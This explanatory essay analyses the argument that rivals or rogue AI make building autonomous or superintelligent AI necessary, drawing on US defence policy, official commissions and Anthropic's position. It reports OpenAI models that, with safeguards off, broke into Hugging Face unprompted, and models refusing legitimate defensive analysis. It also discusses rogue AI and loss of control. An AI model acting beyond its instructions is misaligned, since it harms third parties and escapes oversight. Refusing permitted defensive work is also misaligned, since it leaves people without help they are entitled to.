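# Defensive necessity as a justification for building autonomous AI

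## What is the defensive-necessity argument?

The defensive-necessity argument is that a state or company must build autonomous or superintelligent AI because only such AI can counter what its rivals will have, or AI systems outside anyone's control. Its best-known form concerns the United States and China. American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

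Thiessen (2026), in the newspaper column *The AI danger that matters most?*, explains the argument by drawing on Chris Brose, president of the defence technology firm Anduril. On this view, the United States could have closed a Soviet lead in missiles by speeding up production, but a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI helps to build better AI. Brose wants as much care as is humanly possible, but says "we cannot slow down". President Trump has put the argument more briefly as "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026).

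The argument is also made about attacks that involve no foreign government. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models and datasets. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the models' safeguards for a test, as Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) points out, but nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The models took about 17,000 separate actions over a weekend. NDTV's *AI Is Now Fighting AI And China May Have An Edge* reports that Hugging Face's security team first turned to leading American commercial models, which refused parts of the work because their guardrails could not reliably tell defence from attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese startup Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face, the model went through all 17,000 events and helped engineers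 patch the vulnerability in about an hour, while human analysts would have needed several days. NDTV infers that human analysts may no longer be fast enough on their own.

Both forms rest on six premises:

1. Rivals or rogue agents will have autonomous or superintelligent AI.
2. Their having it would do grave harm.
3. Only AI of the same kind can counter it.
4. Building it is less dangerous to the builder than going without.
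5. Building it does not itself create or worsen the threat.
6. No safer alternative would do.

The conclusion is that one must build autonomous AI quickly. People who make the argument tend to state some of the premises and leave the rest implicit. Brose's remarks, for instance, focus on how bad it would be to fall behind (premise 2) and do not settle whether American speed makes China go faster (premise 5).

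### The terms in the premises

An autonomous AI system pursues goals over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each action. Tool AI, also called non-agentic AI, answers questions, makes predictions or does a bounded task, and pursues no goals of its own. For example, if a bank suspects that someone has broken into its network, an analyst can give a tool the day's logs and ask which entries look wrong. The tool returns a list, and the analyst decides what to do. An autonomous agent would get an instruction like "keep the intruder out". It would then read logs, disconnect machines, reset passwords and rewrite code for as long as necessary, without anyone approving the steps.

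The line between agentic and non-agentic AI is blurry. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system). They propose a "Scientist AI" that would have intelligence but lack the other two. They concede that a bad actor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach some goal, acting on the answer and feeding back what happened.

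Capability is a separate scale from autonomy. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. A system can score high on one scale and low on the other. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were autonomous without being superintelligent, while a Scientist AI could in principle become superintelligent and still only answer questions. The phrase "autonomous or superintelligent" in premise 1 therefore covers two properties, and it matters which one a speaker is worried about. The distinction also matters for premise 3, which states a need for AI *of the same kind*. Whether GLM-5.2, which read logs for a team of engineers, counts as the same kind of system as the attacker depends on which property is meant.

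A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's effective control and against human interests. It need not be malicious, since Bengio and colleagues locate the danger in systems pursuing goals that people specified badly or that training instilled wrongly. Loss of control occurs when the builder of an AI system can no longer correct or stop it. An AI system is aligned when it acts as its designers or users intend. Premise 4 compares the danger of the builder losing control of its own system with the danger of it facing someone else's system without having one of its own.

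A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AGI is usually expected to provide one. AGI systems would automate most or all labour and, working together in large numbers, massively speed up economic and technological progress, which would then lead to military superiority. If AI systems also took over AI research, each generation would speed up the development of the next (an "intelligence explosion"), and a small lead might grow into a decisive one.

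Premise 5 draws on the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations. Steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond, even if neither side wants a conflict. A state that builds a powerful system for protection cannot easily prove that protection is its only purpose, so its rival has to plan around what the system could do. The rival builds too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to start. Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?* describes this pattern in AI, where America cannot slow down because China might get ahead, China cannot because America might, and companies reason the same way about one another. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) shows how American policy looks from Beijing. The United States bans the export of its most advanced AI chips to China. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, urged countries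 to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" in AI, which Mint reads as a jab at that ban. He has also pushed China to build an AI industry that needs no foreign suppliers.

### The rival-state version and the rogue-agent version

The rival-state version has had the closest published reconstruction, and it comes from two opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the view that a nation should race to AGI:

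- AGI, or something comparably powerful, is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gets a decisive advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who that is.
- Some other actor is racing already or probably will.

If all four premises hold, going faster looks like the better move whatever the rival does. The two authors also distinguish a self-interested form of the argument, in which a nation should race because racing benefits it, from a moral form, in which it should race because its victory would be much better for the world. The moral form is more demanding because it requires a reason to trust the winner. Premise 4 belongs to the self-interested form, since it concerns what is "less dangerous to the builder".

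Supporters of this version often grant that AGI could escape control. They commonly reply that developers should solve alignment first, and that progress in alignment depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and could use them to do some of the research. If so, slowing down improves safety less than it seems to, and premise 4 is easier to defend. US security documents, including the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, use the rival-state version of the argument.

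The rogue-agent version starts from a worry that Bengio raises in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Even if we knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, he writes, it is not clear how to stop people from also building potentially rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that "a safe agentic ASI may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Such a system could come from hostile actors who turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or from an uncontrolled superintelligence that someone exploits as a geopolitical threat. They write that regulations and treaties can reduce these risks but cannot remove them. Yet the same paper argues at length against building superintelligent agents on the current path.

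Evidence for one version need not support the other. Proof that Beijing had a crash programme for superintelligence would not show that stopping a stray software agent requires another autonomous agent. Likewise, the speed of the Hugging Face attack is little evidence of whether a lead in AI would let one nuclear power dictate to another. That incident also fits the rival-state story badly, because the attacking models and the victim were American, while the model that helped the defenders was Chinese (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

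Speakers still blend the threat from rival states with the threat from rogue AI. In Tech.co's *OpenAI Leader*, the OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, interviewed more than a month after the breach, warns that people will use open-source models, many of them Chinese, for persistent attacks, and says the targets will need "really superior models" to fend them off. The attackers he describes are people with downloaded software, not a rival state or a rogue AI, but his warning draws some of its force from each of those threats.

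The six premises read differently in the two versions, and different questions test them.

| Premise | With a rival state | With a rogue agent | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. They will have it | Another state is building AGI or superintelligence, or soon will | Some system will escape control, whatever careful developers do | Are rivals building superintelligence, and would a lead be decisive? |
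| 2. Grave harm | The rival gains a decisive advantage | The agent damages networks, infrastructure or people | The same question for states; for rogue agents, does an autonomous threat need an autonomous defence? |
| 3. Only the same kind counters it | Existing weapons and weaker AI would not deter or defeat it | People and tools are too slow or too weak | Does an autonomous threat need an autonomous defence? |
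| 4. Building is the lesser danger | Losing control of one's own AI is less likely, or less bad, than subjection to the rival | The defending system is safer than having no such defender | Could a defensive AI endanger its builder more than the threat does? |
| 5. Building does not feed the threat | The rival would go just as fast anyway | The defender's own work does not supply the next rogue | What do game-theoretic models of the race show, and does the argument create the race it describes? |
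| 6. No safer alternative | Neither agreement nor a capability held in reserve would be enough | Neither regulation nor non-agentic safeguards would be enough | Can a state stay able to build such AI without deploying it, and how do proposals for restraint answer "others will build it anyway"? |

Someone could accept all six premises and still question whether they show that autonomous AI must be built. That depends on when the ethics of self-defence allows a threat to justify building something that is itself dangerous, including to bystanders who never agreed to the risk. The facts relevant to premise 6 are also changing. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Trump said in November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, that the two had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, though the Chinese record of the meeting gives little further detail.

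### Four conclusions: research, build, deploy, race

"We must build it, and fast" combines several recommendations. The mildest is to research whether and how anyone could build such a system safely. Bengio and colleagues recommend only this. They propose using a trustworthy non-agentic AI to help human scientists determine first whether an assuredly safe superintelligent agent is possible and then, if one is possible, how to build it. Premises 1 to 3 only have to be possibly true to justify this research.

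Building means producing a working system, which someone might then keep switched off or confined to a laboratory. Premises 4 and 6 start to matter at this stage, because the danger of losing control begins once the system exists. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, combined building with racing when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

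People can argue for deploying AI, or putting it to work in the world, without any interest in superintelligence. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for faster military use of existing AI, saying that American constraints "create openings" for China and its partners. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, a think-tank commentary, recommends that developers give many more organisations access to models with strong cyber skills. Hugging Face had not qualified for the most capable model when it was attacked, because the developer reserved it for cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure, and nobody can identify the next target in advance. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, tells companies that the AI capabilities that automate attacks can also find and fix weaknesses, and that defenders "need to move now". The two cybersecurity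 recommendations aim to get defences in place before the next attack, and neither depends on reaching some level of AI before anyone else does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of getting there faster than others. Such an actor tries to avoid anything that slows its own work and to slow down its competitors. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a critical opinion piece, identifies both priorities in current US strategy, as "maximum acceleration" and as the denial of chips to Beijing. A race also needs a finishing line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race, and they take the finishing line in the AGI race to be decisive advantage. The step from "build" to "race" therefore requires a claim that the six premises do not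 contain, that coming second is nearly as bad as not having built at all. Brose's idea of a lead that nobody can ever recover is one way to supply that claim.

Someone can accept that a country has to keep building AI and still oppose building it as fast as possible. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on his own industry to slow down. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he also maintained in that essay that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

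## How do United States security documents make the argument?

### The Third Offset and the "Terminator" question

Pentagon officials were debating whether to match a rival's autonomous weapons years before Washington took an interest in AGI. In the mid-2010s the Department of Defense was developing its Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to make up for an opponent's larger forces with better technology. The Pentagon had done this before with tactical nuclear weapons and later with GPS-guided weapons, according to the NZ Herald. This time it looked to AI and robotics. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, expected the 2017 budget to include $12 to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations, Breaking Defense reported.

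Work doubted that the advantage would last. The technology came from commercial companies and software crosses borders easily, so Russia and China could use it too. He also thought authoritarian governments would use it differently, because they see people as "weaknesses in the machine" and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His evidence was that the Soviet Union had planned to fully automate its recon-strike complex (a network linking reconnaissance to long-range weapons), and that Russia's chief of general staff had predicted a fully robotised unit in the near future. A Cold War plan and a forecast are weak evidence for premise 1, that rivals will have autonomous AI, because they show more about what Russian generals had in mind than about what Russia could build.

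*Ground Robotics*, a slide presentation by the defence analyst Scharre, quotes Work asking in May 2016 how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators turn out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad". The worry is that a worse decision made sooner could still win the fight.

Work said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would give machines authority only over "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". In other areas, he expected people working with machines to beat either people or machines alone. He therefore accepted premise 1 but rejected premise 3 (only AI of the same kind can counter it), except where the threat moves too fast for a person to respond.

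Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) covers a speech by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. He described an Israeli experiment with a tank that detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. Automating the last step would take "nothing", he said, and others would do it. He argued that a force that worries less about killing civilians can decide faster, which might leave the United States at a "fundamental disadvantage". As a reason for caution, he cited an image-analysis program that had mistaken a baby with a toothbrush for a boy with a baseball bat.

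Army leaders pushed back the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army undersecretary, said the Army would not compromise on protecting civilians. General David Perkins pointed out that nobody can recall an artillery shell after firing it, and he thought the Army could put weapons with much more autonomy through the same checks it already uses for artillery. A Pentagon spokesman then said that Kendall had never suggested a change of policy. Kendall had stated most of the argument in public, and the department declined to draw the conclusion, though it did fund research.

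### What Directive 3000.09 allows

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It contains no general rule that a person must approve each shot. This wording is looser than "meaningful human control" over lethal systems, which Kendall said American policy requires.

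The current version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop the engagement or request more input from the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off.

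Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review. Suppose that twenty missiles approach a warship from several directions. The crew has seconds to respond, and there are too many missiles for anyone to assign targets by hand. The ship may carry a system that selects the missiles and shoots them down by itself, as long as an operator supervises it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption covers defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and the system may target only objects. Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had supervised defensive weapons like the American Aegis and Patriot in 2016.

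This is the oldest official acceptance of premise 3, but it is narrow. It rests on the need for fast reactions, and it assumes a known kind of target, a specific place to defend and an operator who can shut the system off. A missile interceptor also needs no general intelligence or long-term planning. Anyone who cites Aegis as a precedent for a superintelligent defender has to explain why the reasoning still holds without most of those limits.

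The Department of Defense has slightly widened the exemption from senior review since 2012, when it covered only the defence of manned installations and manned platforms. The 2023 version also covers networked systems located away from the base they defend, and systems that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. One analyst told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, because one that shoots at equipment in its own defence would no longer need senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator", though this probably matters less than it seems, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The organisation also wants strict limits on waivers, which the Deputy Secretary can grant "in cases of urgent military need".

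The directive does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would not cover a software agent that hunts intruders across a network, which is the kind of defender proposed in the rogue-agent version of the argument. It also might not cover an AI system that recommends targets to an officer, unless that system counts as part of a weapon.

The directive makes only part of the defensive-necessity argument. It has requirements about "adaptive adversaries" but makes no claim about what any rival is building, and it neither calls for a race nor forbids autonomous weapons. It comes closest to the argument on premise 4, that building is less dangerous to the builder than going without. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, not as getting the risk as low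 as possible by never engaging. The department accepts some danger from its own weapons and relies on testing and review to keep that danger small.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was chair and Robert Work was vice chair. The commission finished its work in 2021 with its *Final Report*, which contains the best-known official statement of the argument. The report says that using no AI against AI-equipped adversaries "operating at machine speeds" is "an invitation to disaster". The Debrief reported that Work repeated the line almost word for word in public and added that America's major military rivals were "really all in on military AI applications".

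People quote this sentence in support of autonomous defence, but in the next sentence the commission claims only that human operators will not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation, drone swarms or missiles "without the assistance of AI-enabled machines". Tool AI could provide that assistance, as it arguably did for the engineers at Hugging Face. The commission is arguing against facing fast AI without any AI, a position that is easier to defend than premise 3.

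The commission's case about China is stronger in tone. It wrote that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade, and that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. It also claimed that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", which turns an argument for building AI into an argument for building it first. On that basis, it asked for $32 billion a year in non-defence AI research by 2026 and a lead of at least two generations over China in advanced chips.

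The commission is unusual among official bodies in arguing for premise 6, that no safer alternative would do. In a chapter on weapons, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, it gives three reasons against a global ban:

- States had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and still had not agreed on a definition.
- Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the code inside other countries' weapons.
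- Commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", so a ban would mainly bind countries that keep their word.

The verification point is the hardest to answer, since the same drone can be autonomous or not depending on its software. The claim about Russia and China has less support. The commissioners mention that neither country has published anything like Directive 3000.09, that Russia used poorly performing ground robots in Syria, and that a Chinese company advertises a drone that can make lethal strikes autonomously. These points bear on how careful the two countries are, but they are weak evidence of whether either would keep an agreement that served it.

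The commission also did not apply its reasoning consistently. It wanted Russia and China to join the United States in pledging that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify such a pledge but thought it could still be stabilising, because a country that trusts others not to build risky launch systems has less reason to build its own. That is a reply to premise 6, and it also recognises that one side's fear can drive the other side's building. The commission may have treated the two cases differently because handing nuclear launch to a machine is unattractive anyway, whereas autonomous drones are useful. It does not say so, though it remains open to agreements on specific technologies once verification is possible.

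On premise 4, the commission trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures, including Directive 3000.09, which it considered "capable of ensuring" that the United States would field safe and reliable autonomous weapons. It warned that competition would pressure other states to field "new and untested systems and algorithms" and to shorten the time for human oversight. The commission supported building and deploying autonomous weapons with human authorisation and testing in place, and it supported racing to develop AI in general.

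### Adoption and AGI, 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, as its 2023 executive order required. Miller and Lennett (2024) report in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* that it aimed to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI" for national security. The title of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three goals, which are advancing American leadership in AI, using AI for security, and fostering its "safety, security, and trustworthiness". This is an argument for deployment. It assumes that American leadership is valuable, and the stated purpose of adoption does not depend on AGI or on a rival being about to build it.

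A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further. The top recommendation of the 32 in its annual report was the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The commission wanted the government to back AI, cloud and data-centre companies "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put a programme's orders ahead of others.

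This was a call both to build AGI and to race to it. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* quotes the commissioner Jacob Helberg's short supporting argument, that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This supports being early and premise 2, that a rival's possession of AGI would do grave harm. It does not establish premise 1, because historical precedent is not evidence of whether China had an AGI programme in 2024. It also leaves out premise 4. The Manhattan Project's bomb did nothing until somebody dropped it, but AGI might act without anyone choosing to use it.

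Critics noted that the report contained little else on the subject. The newsletter Hyperdimensional found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere in the report's 800 pages outside the recommendation, and wrote that the passage read like an insertion. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence "threadbare". The recommendation was not binding, since the commission only advises Congress, but it put a race to AGI at the top of an official list.

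*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, gives the rival-state version of the argument in its broadest form. It describes a race for global dominance in AI, rather than a race to AGI, and plans to win it through faster innovation, more data centres and power, and technology exports to allies. It also recommends research into making AI systems more interpretable and easier to control, partly because the military cannot rely on systems whose behaviour it cannot predict. On that view, safety research helps the United States deploy AI faster.

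### The Department of War memorandum of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, signed a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that it was one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, and that Hegseth gave a speech on them three days later.

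Hegseth writes near the start that "this transformation is a race", and later that "speed wins". In the public text he refers to "adversaries" without naming a rival state, and he mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. He says that the United States already leads. Most versions of the defensive-necessity argument base their urgency on the danger of falling behind, but Hegseth urges a country that is already ahead to go faster to stay there, and he does not say how large a lead would be enough.

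Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show how this works, with demonstrations due within six months. Two of them bear directly on premise 3. Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to find and test ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. "Decision support" suggests that an officer still decides, but "execution" suggests that the agents might carry out the steps themselves. Hegseth does not say what role a person would have. A third project, Ender's Foundry, builds simulations so that the military can "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries".

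The memorandum's most quoted sentence directly states premise 4: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not estimate either risk, and he never defines alignment, so it is unclear what he means by it.

If Hegseth means "imperfect alignment" as AI researchers would, he is accepting that the department will field AI that sometimes pursues the wrong thing. In government prose, alignment more often means that policies, offices or partners agree with one another. Hegseth uses related words twice elsewhere in the memorandum, both times in this bureaucratic sense. He calls the strategy "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and says existing guidance must be brought to the point where it "aligns with" his directives. The sentences around the disputed phrase are about learning speed, cycle times and adoption rates, which also fits the bureaucratic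 sense. But the memorandum is about AI models, and "imperfect alignment" is how an AI researcher would describe a model that does not quite do what people want. Because the text fits both readings, the sentence does not prove that the Pentagon has knowingly accepted misaligned AI.

The practical instructions matter more than the word, and several of them weaken the checks on which premise 4 depends.

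Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a "primary procurement criterion". This is ambitious but understandable for office software. In a weapon, it would conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires the department to test further changes to a system after its initial operational testing, and to repeat the senior review if a new version differs substantially from the approved one. If a weapon's model were replaced several times a year, the department could have to repeat the testing and review each time.

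**The Barrier Removal Board** meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, contracting and data-sharing rules, and he wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Read literally, this power might extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, which is departmental policy rather than statute, although the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive its senior review. Hegseth neither mentions nor repeals the directive, so its requirement of human judgement over force remained in place.

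**The "any lawful use" clause.** Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include standard language permitting any lawful use, and the department was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Scharre writes in his slides that nothing in the laws of war requires a human rather than a machine to make the decision, as long as the effects of the attack are lawful. Using a weapon that selects its own human targets could therefore be lawful, and the main American restraint on it would be a policy that the department can rewrite.

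The NSCAI was confident that the Pentagon's testing and review would allow America to field autonomous weapons safely. Five years later, Hegseth's memorandum listed test and evaluation among the things slowing America down. Both could be right if much of the testing is slow for no good reason. The memorandum would then need a way to distinguish wasteful checks from those that make a weapon safe, but the measures it sets for the projects are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact.

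Officials give two reasons for moving quickly. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and that the department would match the pace of American industry. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), he has also said that the department has historically made too little use of AI. The second reason is more persuasive, because a department that takes years to approve ordinary software has good reason to speed up even if no rival exists. It does not follow that speed decides wars, or that the department should move as fast on a targeting system as on a chatbot. Annett, in a commentary for the National Defense University, also warns that an emphasis on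 fast decisions tends to make agreement with multinational norms a lower priority.

Hegseth does not address premise 5, that building does not worsen the threat. His memorandum describes an American military that is in an "AI arms race", will push updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" and treats slowness as the greater danger. A Chinese planner who reads this has an obvious reason to hurry too. Hegseth also does not discuss alternatives to racing. The memorandum calls for fast deployment but not for superintelligence. People who cite it as official support for a superintelligence race are combining it with the 2024 recommendation on AGI.

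### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models to the department, would not sign the "any lawful use" clause. In February 2026 it refused to drop two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court.

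The two sides disagreed less about weapons than their quarrel suggests. Dario Amodei had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons, which he allowed might prove critical to national defence, but he thought current frontier models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The department said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product could be used for.

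Much of the dispute therefore concerned who gets to judge premise 4. Anthropic knew more about how its models fail, but the department has the legal responsibility for war and could reasonably fear that a supplier would withdraw a tool during one. If the department did not intend to remove people from these decisions, Anthropic's restriction on weapons would have limited it little in the short run, and it fought the restriction to keep the option of removing them later.

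### Official statements since September 2026

By autumn, the President himself was talking about superintelligence. His slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" reduces the rival-state version of the argument to its claim about decisive advantage. On 26 September 2026 he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI.

On the day of that promise, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls at the companies, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump described it as morally binding. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

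Unlike the January memorandum, the accord implicitly concedes that the danger does not come only from abroad, since there would otherwise be little reason to audit the companies building superintelligence. It calls for better control inside each company, but none of its three measures limits how fast a company may build.

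## How do AI companies make the argument?

Leaders of the companies that signed the White House accord argued for building advanced AI long before the President took up the subject. Their three main arguments are that careful developers must keep making some of the most capable models, because otherwise only careless developers will make them; that democracies must stay ahead of China; and that a company cannot promise much more caution than its competitors show.

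### Careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic exists because of the argument about careful developers. Its founders were researchers who left OpenAI because the pace of progress there alarmed them, according to Transformer, and then started another company that builds the same kind of model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) assumes that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI. If so, it matters a great deal what safeguards each one installs, how closely it inspects its models, and whether it holds one back when something looks wrong. A careful company can also publish safety methods for others to copy, attract staff who care about safety, and tell the public more about the risks. Amodei thought that by doing these things, Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if the company did not exist.

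Whether Anthropic makes AI development safer overall is hard to check, because nobody can observe the world without it. The answer depends on how much the company speeds up AI and how much safer it makes everyone else. Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As evidence that others become safer, he says he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Greater interest doesn't show that they adopted it, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. Still, AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a company that loses recruits over a bad practice has a reason to change it.

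Amodei calls this strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company sets an example and competition for staff, customers and good press pushes others to follow. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". A footnote adds that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case for being at the front, because a close second might have much of the same influence while doing less to speed up the field. Amodei does not say how far behind a company could fall before others stopped paying attention to it.

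His denial covers other companies but not other countries. Shortly afterwards he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's original argument was about careless developers, but the company relies on the China argument when someone asks why it does not stop.

The November essay also contains a mild form of the rogue-agent version. Amodei expects that, if people direct it well, the technology that creates the danger will also be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is a much weaker claim than premise 3, that only AI of the same kind can counter the threat. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives an example of such defensive use. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities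 by itself. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is good evidence that frontier models can help defenders, but much weaker evidence that a defender needs an agent that acts without human approval, because people can review a list of bugs and decide what to patch.

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from the right data and enough computation. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them.

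By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites AI's growing role in building its own successors and the Hugging Face attack as his two reasons. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He still rejects a halt because, he writes, not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

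In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are all reasons to think a pause undesirable. The case that it is infeasible rests on the January essay, and it fits badly with Anthropic's position on computer chips. The company says that Chinese labs "simply do not have sufficient domestic compute to compete" (compute is the processing power used to train and run models). If scarce chips hold China back, the simple formula is not enough to build powerful AI, and the democracies could pause for at least part of their lead without falling behind. Amodei came close to accepting this in September, when he said that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead.

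A commenter in *On The Adolescence of Technology* complains that humanity is on a path "likely to kill literally everyone" and that even "the responsible one" offers only a slight moderation. If the commenter is right about the danger, premise 4 fails regardless of what China does, because a system that kills its builder cannot protect anyone. Amodei's position therefore depends heavily on his belief that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

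He has also given a reason to doubt even a careful AI company. After discussing authoritarian governments in the January essay, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that they control large data centres and the most advanced models, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. On this view, a company's good intentions when it starts are not enough, and somebody has to be able to check that it stays careful once it has the power it sought.

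### Democracies ahead of China

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the key chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits of AI, or face a superior military equipped with it. This goes beyond defence, because a country can protect itself from a rival's AI without changing the rival's form of government. Officials in Beijing could reasonably read the plan as a threat.

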